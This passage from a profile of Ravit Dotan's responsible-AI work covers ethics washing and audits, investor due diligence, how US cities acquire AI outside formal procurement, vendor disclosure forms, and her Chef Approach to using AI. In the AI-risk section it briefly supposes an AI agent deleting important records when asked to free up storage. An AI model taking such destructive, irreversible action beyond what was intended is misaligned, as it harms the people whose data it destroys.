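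She planned to study leadership next, using an established questionnaire in which employees rate their managers, for example on how often they ask what the right thing to do is. She would then test whether companies whose leaders seem more ethical put more responsible AI practices in place. If so, companies might be able to improve their practices by training their leaders. A correlation wouldn't settle this, however, since employees may rate their managers as ethical because the company already behaves well. To show that better leadership causes better practice, researchers would need to change the leadership in some companies and track what happened.

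### The case for policies, audits and regulation

Dotan objects to policies that nobody has built into daily work, but she wants large companies to keep formal policies. She says staff in a big organisation need them to communicate, and her findings about small companies show what can happen without them.

Her remedies are all voluntary, though, and a company engaged in ethics washing has little reason to adopt them. An outside audit could in principle catch such a company. In March 2025 Dotan published a research overview of AI ethics audits that covered their limitations and proposed an alternative. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024) drew on interviews with 34 people in the field across seven countries and found that audits tended to lack strong stakeholder involvement, measures of success and reporting to outsiders. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing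 and Accountability* warns that a poor audit can excuse the harms it claims to reduce.

These are reasons to demand better audits, and they apply at least as strongly to a company that scores itself. The maturity model requires evidence, but that evidence helps only if someone independent sees it.

Regulation could supply the missing incentive. In a policy brief on the *Walking the Walk* research, Stanford HAI argues that regulation has an important role in making companies prioritize AI ethics. Dotan and colleagues chose a voluntary framework partly because companies under less pressure to comply have less reason to game their scores, though such companies also have less reason to do the work. Only 13% of the companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data say they align their strategy with a formal AI governance framework. Altiorem reports that 53% of those that cite one refer to the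 EU AI Act, which is binding law.

According to the theory of decoupling, which Dotan uses, organisations pretend to comply when society demands changes they do not want to make. A law that requires only documents could therefore lead companies to write more of them without changing much else, unless inspectors can also check what the companies do.

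## Investors, public buyers and everyday users of AI

Dotan believes that the people who fund or buy AI, like regulators, can put pressure on the companies that make it. Investors and buyers can ask for evidence of responsible conduct before they pay. A startup may answer an investor's questions because it needs the money, even if it ignores an ethics checklist.

The question Dotan cares about most is what a company measures, and how. Suppose a startup claims that its hiring software is fair. An investor who asks whether it has an ethics policy will learn very little. If the investor asks what the startup measures, the startup might say it compares how often the software recommends men and women. If the investor then asks how it makes that comparison, they might learn that it did so once, on 40 applicants.

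### What investors can ask

By 2022, according to Audible's *Why should Investors care about AI Ethics?* (2022), Dotan was adding AI ethics to ESG questionnaires, which investors use to ask companies about environmental, social and governance matters. She was also developing a toolkit for venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies.

Dotan and Daram Pandian made the case to investors in an article for the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-supported investor network where Pandian worked. They cite OECD figures showing that venture investment in AI rose from $3 billion to about $75 billion in the eight years to 2020, and a 2021 survey of 1,000 companies in which only 5% did not use AI. The survey result seems inconsistent with the census survey Dotan later recalled, in which few businesses used AI. The two surveys presumably covered very different companies, and the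 investment figures support the article's point better.

Dotan's main published framework for investors is a workflow for due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying a stake. *How to invest in Data and AI companies responsibly* (Dotan, 2023) sets out the steps with a sample scorecard. She argues that attention to AI ethics improves both an investor's financial results and their social impact.

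The financial claim is plausible when harming people also hurts the company, for example when a lender is sued because its model illegally discriminates. But if the people harmed are not customers and are unlikely to sue, a careless company may earn more than a careful one. In that case, an investor who cares only about returns has no reason to use the scorecard.

Investors also need some power over the company. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI in the Age of Trump*, which quotes Dotan on the role of investors, mentions that the Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation made a small investment in the AI developer Anthropic to gain some influence there. A small shareholder in a large company can ask questions but can do little if the answers are unsatisfactory. The first investor in a startup with ten employees has far more influence, so Dotan's focus on venture capital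 makes sense.

### How AI gets past city purchasing rules

Governments also buy AI, and Dotan has studied how they choose, contract for and oversee it, a process called procurement. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Dotan was one of the seven authors, and the others worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh, where Pitt Cyber, an institute for technology policy, took part. They presented the study at FAccT in 2025.

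Five of the seven cities had no capacity to build their own AI. For a large purchase, a city usually publishes a request for proposals, scores the bids, watches demonstrations and negotiates a contract. Each step gives staff a chance to ask about accuracy or bias. But the interviewees described several ways for AI to arrive without some or all of these steps:

| Route | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low price | An employee pays with a government purchasing card because the cost is below a set threshold |
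| Free service | An employee starts using a tool such as ChatGPT at no cost |
| Donation | A company, foundation or university gives the city a system |
| Piggyback contract | The city adopts a contract that another government has already negotiated |
| New feature | A vendor adds AI to software the city already uses |

Cost thresholds direct attention to the most expensive purchases, which is sensible for most goods but less so for AI, where price is a poor guide to risk. One interviewee recalled a colleague using a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave its predictive policing technology to New Orleans for free.

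Oversight of acquisitions also varied between cities. In one, IT leaders often learned about cheap purchases only afterwards, while another put even donations through a central review.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches governments outside formal bidding. Their interviews are good evidence that this happens often, but the researchers did not count purchases, so "most" is less certain. They recruited participants through professional contacts, and 10 of the 19 worked for cities with more than 500,000 residents. Small cities may have weaker checks, since their employees were more likely to say they felt behind.

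Even a full review could miss important questions. IT staff usually checked security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. When cities asked harder questions, such as how accurate a system was for different demographic groups, vendors often refused to answer.

Some employees did not know what to do with the answers they got. A privacy manager wondered how to tell whether a reported R-squared value, a statistic for how well a model fits data, was good enough. Dotan's favourite question, which asks what a company measures, only helps buyers who can judge the answer.

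### What the researchers recommend to cities

Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which could also cover free and cheap tools. In some places, the reviewers had no power to stop a purchase. One IT director could, because her city required the review, and she turned down a product when the vendor told her that basic performance information was proprietary. Johnson and colleagues suggest that other cities could give reviewers explicit authority to reject a system that might cause harm.

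They also want cities to develop the skills to test AI themselves. Many interviewees thought testing was the vendor's job, but vendors have little reason to report bad results. One city bought a gunshot detection system and received neither performance evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so its staff devised their own measures. Smaller cities may not have anyone who can do this, so the proposals for standard tests of public-sector AI and independent certification are probably more useful to them.

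Nari Johnson, the study's lead author, later wrote in Tech Policy Press that she and her colleagues did not expect one procurement model to suit every local government.

According to Pitt Cyber's *AI Procurement*, the team also wrote a white paper giving local government employees four points to consider when buying AI. In 2024 the team drew on its interviews in comments to the US Office of Management and Budget, which had asked for information on responsible AI procurement. It is hard to tell whether the comments influenced federal policy. The Trump administration has since revoked the Biden administration's memo on how agencies should govern AI.

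The evidence of an effect on the cities is more direct. Johnson and colleagues report that their conversations with employees often led cities to join networks of other governments, revise their purchasing or adopt AI policies, though this is the researchers' own account.

### Treating procurement as a relationship

Some of the cities took questions from the AI FactSheet, a form published by the GovAI Coalition. The coalition began in 2023 as a group of state and local governments and now has more than 600 public-sector members. The form asks vendors 23 open-ended questions, including how they measure performance and what results they get. It is therefore a fair test of what happens when buyers ask the kind of question Dotan recommends.

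In a 2026 FAccT paper that Dotan co-wrote, Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed forms. Two reviewers independently scored the answers from 1 to 3 using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from the public sector.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on this. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor disclosed only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy.

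Even the forms with numbers could be hard to use. One vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". The buyer needs to know what was in the test, because a chatbot might reach that figure by answering easy questions about library opening hours while getting most questions about housing benefits wrong.

The interviews help explain the poor answers. Agencies wanted evidence of quality, but many vendors saw the form as marketing, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Vendors also worried that public records laws would reveal their methods to competitors. Some built their products on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and did not know what data it was trained on.

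Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the form to start a conversation with the vendor. If a vendor writes that people check the system for bias, for example, the agency can ask what those checks involve. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone and want agencies to add audits, pilots or tests of their own. Governments could also tell each other how past purchases went.

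In her newsletter post *New research*, Dotan goes further and says agencies should judge these forms on whether they are informative enough to start a conversation, and should not use them to assess quality. She expects vendors to disclose more as the relationship grows.

The evidence that the forms are inadequate is much stronger than the evidence that relationships will fix the problem. One agency employee described a vendor that answered openly, if imperfectly, because the vendor felt safe. But the team did not track purchases to see whether trust usually leads to better disclosure, and the earlier city study gives some reason for doubt. Some vendors in that study still withheld data and refused requests after signing contracts, and cities found it hard to leave. A city should insist on the important answers before it signs, when it has the most leverage.

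Close relationships with city hall could also give a vendor an unfair advantage over an unknown rival. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that standard procedures help to prevent corruption. An agency can reduce the risk of favoritism by asking every serious bidder follow-up questions.

The results may also make the market look better than it is. Everyone interviewed was involved with the coalition or with agencies that work with it. The forms came from vendors willing to fill them in, and vendors that avoid disclosure altogether are probably no better.

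### Teaching people to use AI

Dotan has increasingly focused on people who use AI in their own work. In December 2024, Dotan published prompts meant to reduce bias in generative AI, along with results from an experiment on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such prompts are appealing because users can change what they ask a chatbot but can't retrain it. The companies have since replaced those models, and a prompt that helps with one model may not help with the next. Users also can't easily check whether a prompt works, because bias often appears only when many answers are compared, such as job references for men and women with the same record.

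She then developed a broader method, presented in *Introducing: The Chef Approach to AI*. In her view, most people treat AI like takeout, ordering a finished email or image with little control over what arrives. She thinks this often produces poor work and leaves people dependent on chatbots. In the Chef Approach, a person breaks the task into parts, chooses where AI would help, and makes the decisions throughout.

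Dotan's main example is Emily Crookston, who ghostwrites business books. The two divided Crookston's work into developing ideas, outlining, writing and capturing the client's voice. For outlines, they built a chatbot that guides Crookston through creating and revising several options so she can compare them. Dotan reports that Crookston went from handling six clients a year to being able to manage up to 100, and reached $100,000 in revenue within eight months.

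This is one client's story, told by the person who built the tool and teaches the method. The figure of 100 is Crookston's capacity, not her actual number of clients. If she works 250 days a year, 100 clients would get two and a half days each, compared with about 42 for six clients. She may now offer a different service, but it is hard to see how she could give each book the same attention.

Dotan's other detailed case involves the same client. In *How to use AI for brainstorming without cognitive decline*, she warns against letting chatbots do our thinking and cites an MIT study that found reduced brain activity in people who used them. Reduced activity during a task does not by itself show a lasting decline.

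As an alternative, she describes a wedding-planning chatbot. The first version questioned couples before making suggestions. Crookston found it boring, so in the next version couples pick a tarot-style card and reflect on the picture. Crookston tested the chatbot with a focus group. The case shows that a chatbot can draw ideas out of people, but showing that they think better as a result would require a comparison with ordinary chatbot use.

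In May 2026 Dotan announced a project on the translation profession in *Can translators rebuild their field with AI?* (Dotan, 2026). She helps lead the project, a collaboration with FIT Europe, which brings together 58 European associations of translators and related professionals. She writes that machine translation was hurting translators long before generative AI, and that they now face severe economic pressure and have lost control over their work. Later that month she was still looking for allies to take part, according to Reletter's *The AI Treasure Chest*, a listing of her newsletter. These announcements are therefore evidence of the project's aims but not of its results.

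Translators will be a harder case than Crookston, who runs her own business and can redesign her working day. A translator who corrects machine output for an agency, at a rate the agency sets, can't do that just by learning to use AI well. The associations may be able to help if they can also influence how agencies and clients buy translation.

### Her views on AI risk

Dotan believes that the harm AI does depends heavily on what people use it for. She also thinks existing norms apply to AI. On this view, an employer who must not discriminate against older applicants still has that duty when software makes the choice. She objects to both hype and fear-mongering, which she thinks mislead people about the technology.

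Still, Dotan told ImpactAlpha that she had "huge concerns" about a technology with uses ranging from pornography to weapons. She sees problems with open-source models, which people can use with little oversight, and with closed ones, which outsiders can't inspect and which give their owners a lot of power. This leaves a dilemma about how widely developers should share their models.

Dotan called a new deepfake law "groundbreaking" in a September 2024 newsletter headline. She was fairly calm about AI policy under Donald Trump, telling ImpactAlpha that he might have a different version of responsible AI but had not thrown everything out. These remarks are about misuse and oversight, not about whether developers should pause work on more powerful models.

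One reply to her emphasis on use is that some risks come from a model's general capabilities, whatever its user intends. A model that can help hospital staff find and fix security flaws in their software can also help an attacker find them. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf, might delete important records when asked to free up storage space.

Dotan could answer that building and releasing a model are also choices, and that buyers can ask how the developer tested the model for such dangers. But a city buying a chatbot often deals with a vendor that knows little about the underlying model, so someone has to ask the company that trained it.

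### TechBetter in 2026

Alongside her advisory work, Dotan now builds custom AI tools for clients. She has developed a course on the Chef Approach and had piloted the course three times by the time she announced the method.

Dotan's newsletter, The AI Treasure Chest, has free and paid posts and had reached 69 issues by June 2026. Reletter describes it as weekly but lists no issues for about six months before May 2026. When Dotan returned that month, she told readers she was "knee-deep" in working out how AI could create a better future for the workforce.
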